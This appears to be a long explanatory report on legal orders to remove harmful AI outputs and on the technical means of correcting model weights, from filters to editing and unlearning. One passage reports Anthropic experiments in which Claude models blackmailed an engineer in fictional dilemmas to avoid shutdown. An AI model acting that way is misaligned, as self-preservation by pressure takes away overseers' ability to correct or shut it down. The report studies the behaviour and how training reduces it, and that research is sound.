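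The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require the network to do anything about the image generator. The network can leave the model's weights alone, add no filter for Marsh and keep accepting her staff photo. If the user generates a second picture on Tuesday, with a different pose, Marsh has to find it and send another request, and the network gets another 48 hours. If the user posted a new picture every day, Marsh reported each one immediately and the network always took the full 48 hours, there would soon always be two pictures online, even though the network had met every deadline.

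Marsh could not use this procedure if the user kept the picture private, because it covers only images published on the platform. The Act's criminal offences also concern publishing an image or threatening to, not making one. A separate image app without a public feed probably falls outside the removal duty, since it is not mainly a forum for users' content. A picture of Marsh in a bikini would not count as an intimate image, because the Act uses the definition in an earlier federal law, which broadly requires nudity or sexual activity.

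The network could choose to go further and refuse the staff photo as an input. All the pictures start from that photo, so refusing it would probably stop more of them than searching for copies of the outputs.

### Copies, variations and private chats

The British duty extends to content the provider identifies as "substantially the same" as the reported image. That might include the same picture of Marsh with a new background. A different picture made from the same photo is a harder case, partly because platforms usually find copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each reported image and comparing it with the codes of new uploads. Some hashes still match after an image is cropped or compressed, but a newly generated picture will usually have a different hash even if it shows the same woman.

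The UK government wants platforms to delete a reported image automatically whenever it is uploaded again, so that victims have to report it only once. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Matching new uploads to reported images would help someone whose picture keeps being reposted much more than someone whose harasser generates a new one each time.

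British law also has a gap for private conversations with chatbots. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover an image a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot. For pornographic images, the relevant duty is to use age checks to keep children out. The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the online safety duties to AI services, according to Osborne Clarke, but they are not known to have done so.

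### Duties that apply before anyone complains

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, also makes it a crime to make or supply a tool "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a prison sentence of up to three years. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would see it that way. This clearly describes a "nudify" app but is a less obvious fit for a general-purpose image model. The model's developer also has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to make such images without consent.

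A developer could take those steps in the training data, the weights or a filter, since the Act does not specify where. But the word "all" makes it risky to rely on one filter if other precautions were available. The offence also has no 48-hour deadline. A company can spend months on a model before releasing it, which leaves time to correct the model itself in ways that no takedown deadline allows.

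Section 99 also provides for takedown by websites that store other people's files. A site commits no offence by storing a generator that a user uploaded if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. The item removed in that case is the generator itself, which is stored at an address.

India now also requires platforms to do more to detect unlawful synthetic content proactively, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Accounts differ on whether this duty covers text. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, includes text in *India's 2026 IT Rules Amendment*, while Singh describes only audio and visual material. If Singh is right, the duty would cover a fake video of Marsh in handcuffs but not a chatbot's written claim that she was convicted.

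### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, which they could do just by tagging its account, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, according to Particle's *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes*. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) noted that thousands of the images appeared to show minors. Even if the estimate is several times too high, removing pictures one at a time on request could not have kept up.

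X first limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, which Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026) describes as a response to political pressure. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit images of real people in revealing clothing. It would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted in Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing*.

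The location limit in that quotation belongs to the second restriction, the block on generating images. *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, by the US law firm Crowell & Moring, applies it to the editing ban as well, so it is uncertain where the editing ban applies. The block on generating images covered the Grok account and Grok inside X. The announcement does not mention Grok's separate app and website.

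The location block was almost certainly an output-layer correction. People in different countries were presumably using the same model, so X had to apply the block in software that checked each user's location. X could have changed the weights to stop Grok from editing such images, but given how quickly it acted, it more likely used a filter or an instruction.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. This is evidence of poor removal, but weaker evidence that the January restrictions failed, because a company can stop making new images and still leave the old ones online.

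### Which powers made X act?

None of the new removal deadlines had taken effect by the time of the January change, so they did not force it. India's began in February, the American one in May and the British one in June. X may have been preparing for the American deadline, which Congress had set the previous year, but it could have met that deadline without restricting what Grok generated.

Ofcom had stronger powers at the time. The Online Safety Act already required X to take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering illegal intimate images, and to remove such images swiftly. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It could fine X or, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the site in the UK. On 14 January the Prime Minister told Parliament he had been informed that X was acting to comply fully with British law, and X's announcement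 followed. The next day Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Muvija M, reporting for Reuters, attributed the change to concerns among regulators around the world.

X's reference to places "where it's illegal" also suggests that the law mattered. In the UK, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent became an offence only on 6 February, but sharing one was already illegal. When Grok answered a public request on X, it made and published the picture in one step, so limiting what it generated was an obvious way to reduce illegal sharing. But X also faced public anger and talk of a ban, and the timing does not show how much these influenced X compared with Ofcom's legal powers.

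Other regulators acted after the restrictions. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (Bellissens (2026), *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). It is examining whether X did so before adding Grok's functions to its platform. On 3 February the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating both X and xAI. It is looking at how xAI developed Grok as well as how the companies deployed it, so of these inquiries, its investigation bears most directly on the model itself. Ofcom said the same day that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

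Ofcom's investigation into illegal content on X was still open in October, nine months after X announced its restrictions on Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), officials had found that some accounts without verified ages could still reach pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case without making a finding.

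## When does a legal order reach the model itself?

A company can meet most of the duties described so far without changing a model's weights. Copyright is different because it restricts making copies, even ones nobody sees. If the weights contain a copy of a protected text, hiding the text from users does not end the infringement. A German court applied this reasoning to ChatGPT in November 2025.

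### Nine songs in the weights

GEMA, which manages rights for Germany's composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that its training data contained the lyrics. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of 11 November 2025, concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The same regional court later ruled on Google's AI Overviews.

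GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. Without searching the web, it reproduced recognisable passages from all nine songs, sometimes with invented lines mixed in. For "36 Grad" it gave the chorus word for word and then made up a verse.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show how far a user can steer a chatbot, it submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks whose one-word answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had obtained the lyrics with simpler prompts. It also found the lyrics too long and complex for the chatbot to have produced them by chance.

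The court then had to decide whether memorised lyrics are a copy. EU law protects authors against copying "by any means and in any form", and German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it lets people perceive the work, with a device if necessary. OpenAI argued that nobody can identify a set of numbers in the model that represents a particular song, but the court held that this wasn't required. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards part of the recording, and some image files scatter a picture's information throughout the file. It was enough that anyone could retrieve the lyrics by asking a chatbot a simple question and reading the answer on a screen.

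This is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's view that a model holds only fragments and the relationships between them. But the two were interpreting different laws, and a definition of copying does not determine what counts as personal data.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, which means analysing works by computer to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training text, but not copies that remain in the model, because they serve no further analysis. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Technical limits therefore made OpenAI's position worse, whereas they may excuse a company under the GDPR's accuracy principle.

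A week earlier, England's High Court had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). It held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's photographs. The law differed between the two cases, and so did the facts, since GEMA could point to chatbot answers that reproduced its members' lyrics.

### What a filter would leave undone

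The Munich court made two orders. One forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in language models, "as happened in" GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The other forbids it from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's answers. Each carries a maximum penalty of €250,000 per breach, the same as the later order against Google.

A filter could satisfy the order on answers if it also caught altered versions of the lyrics, but it could not satisfy the order on models. According to LG München I, a copy still counts as one even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights.

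The court did not order OpenAI to retrain or destroy its models. Destruction is a separate remedy that German copyright law allows only where it is proportionate, and GEMA had not asked for it. OpenAI could train a model that does not contain the lyrics, stop running the old models in Germany, or buy a licence. GEMA would probably prefer the licence, since it has made clear that it wants fees for both training and outputs (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). If OpenAI paid those fees, it could leave the weights unchanged.

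The ruling would not help Ellen Marsh much, because she owns no copyright in a false story about her. If the chatbot had memorised a blog post accusing her of fraud, the blogger would have the copyright claim.

GEMA also brought a claim closer to Marsh's, and lost. ChatGPT had attributed garbled lyrics to the real songwriters, and GEMA asked the court to forbid this under the German right of personality, which can protect people against false attributions. The court found that the texts were altered versions of the songwriters' own work, and that the errors affected only their professional lives and did them no serious harm. An invented conviction is much more damaging, so the court's reasons do not rule out a claim by Marsh. But GEMA's claim concerned what ChatGPT told users, so even winning it would not have required a change to the weights.

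### Why the court refused OpenAI six months

OpenAI told the court that removing particular content from a trained model was impossible given the current state of research. It asked for at least six months before any ban took effect because of the development work involved. It also warned that a broad order would make it consider withdrawing its service from Germany. In a separate argument about money, it said that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating there.

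The court refused to give OpenAI the six months. It reasoned that injunctions always cause hardship, that OpenAI had not shown any special hardship and could take a licence, and that other companies offer the same technology. Its main reason was that OpenAI had already had enough time. GEMA's lawyers had sent a warning letter on 6 November 2024, a year and five days before the judgment, and GEMA sued a week later, according to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI itself said that training a new model takes six months, so the court concluded that OpenAI could have trained one while the case was running.

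OpenAI's estimate also weakened its argument for a higher security. Someone who enforces a German judgment before the appeal is over usually has to provide security in case the judgment is overturned. OpenAI wanted the amount to reflect about 18 months of lost profit. The court said OpenAI could count only six months of losses because it could train a new model in that time, and that it had not substantiated even those losses. The court set the security at €200,000 for each of the two orders.

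The court assumed that a new model would solve the problem, but it would do so only if OpenAI kept the lyrics out of the training text or removed enough duplicates to stop the model memorising them. Engineers could probably do this for nine famous songs. But the same reasoning applies to every protected text a model has memorised, and no developer has a complete list of those.

The court counted time from the warning letter, which gave companies a reason to start work on the weights when a serious complaint arrives. Companies that have already lost have no added reason to prefer retraining. If a company faces an immediate ban and has not started, retraining would take too long, so it can only pay for a licence or withdraw the model.

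### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI said that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal, according to RTTNews' *German court rules against OpenAI for using song lyrics without license*. A month later, Preiss and Hersey (2025) reported in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* that the company had decided to appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. It was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, and no decision is known to have followed. Some German scholars agree with the court that the model contains a copy, according to the law professor Achim Förster (2026).

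There is no public record that OpenAI has responded to the judgment by retraining a model, buying a licence from GEMA or leaving Germany. It is also not known whether GEMA has provided the security it needs to enforce the orders during the appeal.

OpenAI no longer offers either model in ChatGPT, but neither removal appears to have been a response to the judgment. It withdrew GPT-4 on 30 April 2025, more than six months before the judgment. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 along with several other older models, and said that few people still used it. AI companies replace their models so often that a model may be withdrawn before an appeal court has ruled on it.

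The order on models is not limited to those two models, so it would also cover a newer one that had memorised the same lyrics. GEMA would have to prove the memorisation, and its evidence so far came from ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI now blocks lyrics in those answers, it also hides the easiest evidence that the weights contain them. Researchers can instead measure the probability a model assigns to each next word, which is unusually high for memorised text, but they need access to those probabilities, which ordinary users of the app do not have.

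Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies may comply through a mix of filters, internal guidelines, licences and retraining of later versions. This is sensible advice about risk, but filters and guidelines affect only a model's answers, so a company that relied on them alone would still breach the order on models.

### The Suno judgment

The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026. LG München I (2026) was a case between GEMA and Suno, an American company whose software generates songs on request. It concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of the software, and five songs and the chorus of a sixth, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool".

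GEMA's evidence was less clear-cut than it had been against OpenAI. Its staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics and title, along with a style such as "Disco, late 70s". They did this 338 times in all and chose the most striking result for each song. Suno objected that the lyrics had already fixed much of the rhythm and melody. The objection is serious, although the same words can be set to many tunes.

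Suno also argued that its model was too small to store even 1 percent of the training data. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the training data contained millions of recordings and a fraction of 1 percent could still include thousands of songs. Models are also most likely to memorise works that appear many times. The court played the originals and the generated versions at the hearing and ruled largely for GEMA.

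By then Suno had filters meant to stop users from entering protected lyrics, and a procedure for reporting infringing songs. GEMA replied that Suno introduced these measures only after GEMA sued, and that they did nothing about what the model had memorised. Despite the measures, the court issued an order about the weights.

| Forbidden act | OpenAI, November 2025 | Suno, July 2026 | Would an output filter be enough? |
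|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the works to train a model | Not in dispute | Yes, in the United States | No |
| Storing the works in the weights | Yes | Yes, in Germany | No |
| Offering a model that contains the works | No separate order | Yes, in Germany | Probably not |
| Reproducing the works in outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also catches altered versions |

Suno's model was on German servers because a contractor kept copies close to users. Suno could stop storing the songs in Germany by moving those copies abroad, but it would still be offering the model there, so the order on offering the model would still apply.

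The order on training is the most ambitious, because a German court is forbidding an American company to copy songs in America. It may be difficult to enforce. When discussing its jurisdiction, the court observed that a state can enforce judgments in another state's territory only if that state agrees. The judgment was not yet final when *KI-Urteil* reported it.

Suno had already settled a separate American copyright dispute with Warner Music in November 2025, when the two companies announced that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. This link between a lawsuit and a new model is clearer than any known link in GEMA's case against OpenAI. But the settlement was also a business partnership that gave Suno the right to use Warner's music.

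### An American agreement about outputs

Music publishers in the United States have obtained less from Anthropic. Concord, Universal and others sued the company in October 2023 because its chatbot, Claude, reproduced song lyrics. In *Concord v. Anthropic* they asked for a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is running, requiring Anthropic to stop Claude from giving out their lyrics and to stop using the lyrics to train new models.

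The two sides settled the first part, and Judge Eumi Lee approved their agreement in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to the input and output of future models. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply. They can take any remaining dispute to the judge.

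Judge Lee refused the second part in March 2025. The publishers had not shown that training would cause harm that money could not later compensate for, and they had not clearly defined which songs the ban would cover.

She did not decide whether Claude's weights contain copies of the lyrics, so her decision does not contradict the Munich court's. The agreement lets Anthropic keep its existing weights, but it has one advantage over a single retraining because it applies to every later model. A company that removes lyrics from one model can easily reintroduce them when it trains the next.

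American copyright law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, but none is known to have ordered the destruction of a general-purpose language model. In 2025, Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a separate suit by book authors, for $1.5 billion. It agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but did not have to destroy any model.

### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models, mostly when they had obtained the data unlawfully. The idea is that a company should not keep a product built with data it had no right to use.

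Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it kept photos after users closed their accounts. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos.

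The second example is Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by the company formerly known as Weight Watchers. According to the FTC, the app collected children's personal information without proper parental consent. In a 2022 settlement the company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms derived from it.

These orders covered whole models, so nobody had to find one person's data in the weights. Covering the whole model is fast, and it is proportionate if the model does one job and much of its training data is tainted. Everalbum could in principle build another face recognition model from photos that people had agreed to share.

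A general chatbot draws on text from millions of sources, and a complaint like Marsh's concerns a tiny part of it. A regulator would find it hard to justify deleting the whole model over one false statement. Both companies also settled, so no court tested how far the FTC's power extends.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is closer to Marsh's because it concerned false accusations. Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, but the system also flagged innocent customers. Staff then followed, searched or accused them. The 2023 settlement banned the company from using such systems for security for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. So inaccuracy can lead to the deletion of a model, at least when the system has a narrow purpose and serves it badly. The FTC also questioned OpenAI in 2023 about ChatGPT's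 false statements about people, but no order is known to have resulted.

### China's three-month rule

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed a fixed deadline for changing a model, which no other law discussed here contains. Article 15 of its draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to filter prohibited content that they found or that users reported. Companies would also have had three months to use further training or similar methods to prevent the model from generating that content again.

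This would have suited Marsh well. A filter would have stopped the accusation quickly, and the company would then have had to do more than filter. The draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, so an invented conviction would have breached it. The company could have completed a round of post-training within the three months, but this could not have guaranteed that the model would never repeat the accusation.

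The final rules, in force since 15 August 2023, are milder. Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. It must then correct the problem through measures "such as" further training, and report to the authorities. The regulator dropped the three-month deadline and the explicit duty to prevent the content from returning. It also replaced the requirement that content be true and accurate with a duty to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

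The final text is unusual because it still mentions training, but a company could argue from the words "such as" that a better filter is enough. Marsh could probably still invoke Article 14, since the rules forbid violating other people's right to their reputation.

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, recommends both kinds of correction. Under it, companies should keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and use targeted further training to fix safety problems they discover while running the service. It does not set a deadline for the training.

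There is no known published case of a Chinese authority ordering a company to retrain a model under Article 14. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a more modest remedy after finding that an AI company's website had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The company had to take technical measures, such as keyword filtering, so that ordinary requests would no longer produce pictures of him. The court refused the rights holder's request to have the Ultraman pictures deleted from the training data, because the company was using another firm's model and had not trained it.

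The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that Chinese regulators never ask for retraining. Many public chatbots must be assessed and registered before release, and regulators can demand changes at that stage without publishing anything.

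## Can a model be corrected within a legal deadline?

Changing a model's weights can be quick. In *OBLIVIATE*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2025) made a language model unlearn 400 technical documents in about 17 minutes, which would fit within even India's two-hour takedown deadline. Checking whether a false statement is gone and what else the change damaged takes longer, and researchers still disagree about how to test this.

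Most published experiments use open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Commercial chatbots usually run on much larger models, so the results are only a rough guide to what OpenAI or Google could do.

### Retraining without the data

If the false accusation against Ellen Marsh came from a blog post, engineers would delete the post from the training text, start again from random weights, and repeat the initial training, the post-training and the tests. If A is the training procedure, D all the training data, D_f the part to forget and D_r the rest, the original weights are A(D) and the retrained weights are A(D_r).

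Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing weights with the same probability distribution as A(D_r). A corrected model that only agrees with a retrained one on a list of test questions doesn't meet this definition.

A variant that needs less computation splits the data into portions, trains on each separately, and later retrains only the portion that contained the deleted text. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) says even this takes too much computation to be practical for large language models.

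A model retrained without certain text can still answer some questions about it. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) compared unlearning methods with a model trained only on the BBC news articles that were meant to be kept. That model scored 46 on questions about those articles and 38 on questions about the excluded ones. It could presumably answer the latter because news stories overlap and many answers are guessable. A score of zero on the excluded articles would therefore be a sign that an unlearning method had removed too much.

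### Further training on corrected answers

Engineers can instead continue training the finished model. For Marsh, they would write a few hundred questions about her in different forms, each with a correct answer. A program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make those answers more probable. The engineers mix in ordinary examples to protect the model's other abilities, and then test it. The model becomes less likely to repeat the accusation, but mainly in conversations that resemble the questions about Marsh.

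Experiments at Anthropic show how narrow the result can be. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test dilemmas and showed the assistant behaving well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 percent.

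But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on another set of examples, in which the assistant advises people facing their own dilemmas, improved the test results as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data and also led to better results in an audit.

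These experiments concern behaviour rather than facts about people, but a model trained to answer direct questions about Marsh correctly might likewise still use the accusation in other tasks. A change to the weights can therefore be as narrow as a filter. Its narrowness may also be harder to notice, because the company would naturally test the model with the kinds of questions it used for training.

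The format of the training examples matters too. Kutasov and colleagues taught models the content of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Models trained on documents recalled the content better and made up less than models trained on chats with the same content. The researchers suspect that chat examples can teach a model that the assistant tends to make things up on that topic. A company that wants its chatbot to describe Marsh accurately might do better to train it on many versions of a short written profile than on questions and answers.

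### Editing a single association

Model editing treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Here the false fact is (Ellen Marsh, convicted of, fraud). In the approach called locate-then-edit, engineers look for the weights that contribute most when the model completes "Ellen Marsh was convicted of". They then calculate a small change, ΔW, that leads to a different object, and add it to the old weights W:

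W_edited = W + ΔW

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks four things after an edit: whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, whether unrelated answers stay the same, and whether the model draws the right conclusions from the new fact. A model would fail the last check if it said Marsh had no conviction but advised a school not to hire her because of her record.

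They tested several methods on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Three of the results, in percent, show the range.

| Method | How it works | New answer after one edit | New answer after a long series of edits | Right conclusions after a long series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Changes the weights | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | Changes the weights, with limits meant to protect other knowledge | 43 | 46 | 8 |
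| SCR | Looks up the corrected fact and gives it to the model as text | 85 | 90 | 45 |

AlphaEdit did better on an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it produced the new answer 69 percent of the time, and 56 percent of the time when the question was reworded. Reasoning models are harder to edit because they can start with the corrected answer and then reason their way back to the old one. SCR gave the best results but made replies slower. It uses retrieval and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is an output-layer correction.

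Part of the problem may be that a small edit can cause a large disturbance. Ren, Song and colleagues describe a model's internal signals as varying along many directions, some strongly and others hardly at all. They measure the relative disturbance along direction k as

R_k = √n × |c_k| / σ_k

where n is the number of sample inputs, c_k the change that the edit causes along that direction, and σ_k a measure of how much the signals normally vary there. If R_k is above 1, the disturbance is larger than the normal signal. In the layers they examined in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weakest direction was more than four million times weaker than the strongest, so even a tiny c_k can matter. For several methods, larger disturbances went together with worse results. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it does not imply that every editing method must fail.

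Newer methods seem to hold up much longer. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined two editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, across 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both editors rescale the signals used for each edit according to running statistics from all the earlier edits, and their performance collapsed without this step. With it, later edits worked better when the researchers had made the earlier edits than when they had skipped them. Older warnings that a long series of edits will ruin a model are therefore out of date for at least some methods.

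Standard tests can miss damage, though. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a gentle form of further training. The model's score on a general-knowledge test stayed at 62.75 percent. Anand also asked about facts that none of the edits had touched, giving the model a mix of correct, outdated and misleading retrieved documents with each question. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 59.2 to 47.1 percent. The test was deliberately hard, but a chatbot with web search routinely does a version of this task and needs the same ability to tell Marsh from an accountant with the same name.

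In three of Anand's five combinations of model and method, 1,000 edits reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of guessing, while the measured success rate of the edits stayed at 100 percent. A developer would quickly notice a model this damaged but could more easily overlook the loss of judgement about documents.

### Training in reverse

Machine unlearning usually starts from a forget set, the examples whose influence engineers want to remove. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on them. Its objective is

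L_GA = E[log π_θ(y | x)], averaged over the pairs (x, y) in D_f

where θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt, y for the text to forget, π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives y after x, and E for the average. The program adjusts θ to make L_GA as small as possible. If x is "Ellen Marsh was convicted of" and y is "fraud", each step makes "fraud" less likely.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this can wreck other abilities. Engineers therefore often add a second term:

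L = L_f + λL_r

L_f is the forgetting objective, such as L_GA. L_r measures either the model's error on text it should keep or how far its answers on that text have moved from the original model's. The coefficient λ sets the weight of L_r.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forgetting term itself:

L_NPO = −(2/β) × E[log σ(−β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))], averaged over D_f

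Here π_ref is the probability under the model before unlearning, β is a positive number the engineers choose, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The ratio r = π_θ/π_ref measures how much less likely the text has become. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO pushes 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as hard as gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, once the text is a hundred times less likely, NPO pushes only about 2 percent as hard. Ren and colleagues explain in their survey of unlearning that this weaker push makes the model deteriorate far more slowly than it does under gradient ascent.

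The *OBLIVIATE* experiments show the difference. Before unlearning, a model correctly answered 37.6 percent of four-option questions about the Harry Potter books and 46.4 percent of general-knowledge questions. Gradient ascent reduced these scores to 26.4 and 26.9 percent, both close to guessing, and the model could no longer write fluently. NPO did less damage but also removed less knowledge of the books, with scores of 30.7 and 44.9 percent. The paper's own method trains the model never to produce certain target words, and also trains it on similar books and encyclopedia text. With this method, the model scored 25.8 and 45.6 percent.

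That is an impressive result for a series of novels full of distinctive names. The accusation against Marsh contains words such as "fraud" and "convicted" that also appear in many accurate answers, so a method that targets words would need more care.

In Suriyakumar and colleagues' test with BBC articles, gradient ascent reduced the scores for both the excluded and the included articles to zero. NPO, with an added term to preserve the text to keep, scored 29 and 34, compared with the retrained model's 38 and 46. A method that does not change the model's weights came closest to retraining, at 36 and 44. It trains two small helper models, one on the text to forget and one on the text to keep, and uses the difference between them to adjust the main model's choice of each word. The researchers could not run the weight-changing methods on a model with 70 billion weights using eight high-end graphics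 processors. This shows that such methods need a lot of hardware, but it does not rule them out for a large company like OpenAI, which has many more processors.

### Hundreds of requests, one after another

A chatbot company would receive complaints every week and have to keep correcting a model it had already corrected. To simulate this, *FIT to Forget* used up to 300 successive requests about synthetic personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B after all 300 requests. In the second column, 1 means the model treats the forgotten texts exactly as a model never trained on them would.

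| Method | Match on forgotten texts | General knowledge (percent) | School mathematics (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the texts | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

FIT, the researchers' own method, discards parts of a request that repeat earlier ones. It then chooses a gentler or stronger unlearning method depending on how much the text affects the model, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, FIT left general knowledge almost unchanged, but the mathematics score was 74.3 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the model that never saw the texts.

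Discarding repetition matters because similar requests push the weights in the same direction. After hundreds of complaints about false convictions, a model might stop using the word "convicted" correctly before it had forgotten every accusation. But the names in those complaints differ, and a filter that treated two people's requests as duplicates would leave the false claim about one of them uncorrected. FIT therefore has a second check for parts that look repetitive but still affect the model. *FIT to Forget* also mentions the risk that someone could file many requests to damage a model.

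Unlearning can also change behaviour in areas it wasn't meant to affect. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made two small models unlearn refusals in one area of safety. The models then refused less often in other areas, including requests involving bias, while their general-knowledge scores fell by about one point or less. Adding examples from the affected areas restored much, but not all, of the lost behaviour. The models unlearned a habit of refusing, so the experiment doesn't show that removing a claim about Marsh would have the same effect. But it means that a company should test more than general knowledge before releasing a model it has altered in this way.

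### Gone or only hidden?

A model can stop repeating a fact and still hold it internally. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 publicly available models that researchers had made unlearn facts about fictional authors. They asked the models questions that pointed to an author without giving the answer. When a model no longer produced the answer, they checked whether the information still appeared in its intermediate calculations. A score of 0 meant the information was no more accessible than in a model never trained on facts about the authors, and 1 meant it was as accessible as in the model before unlearning.

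Of the 398 models, 85 percent retained more access to information about the authors than a model never trained on it. Results varied widely by method, with a median score of 0 for NPO and 1 for a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know", which left the information as accessible as before. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also found that a simple analysis of a model's internal signals could still recover information about the forgotten data.

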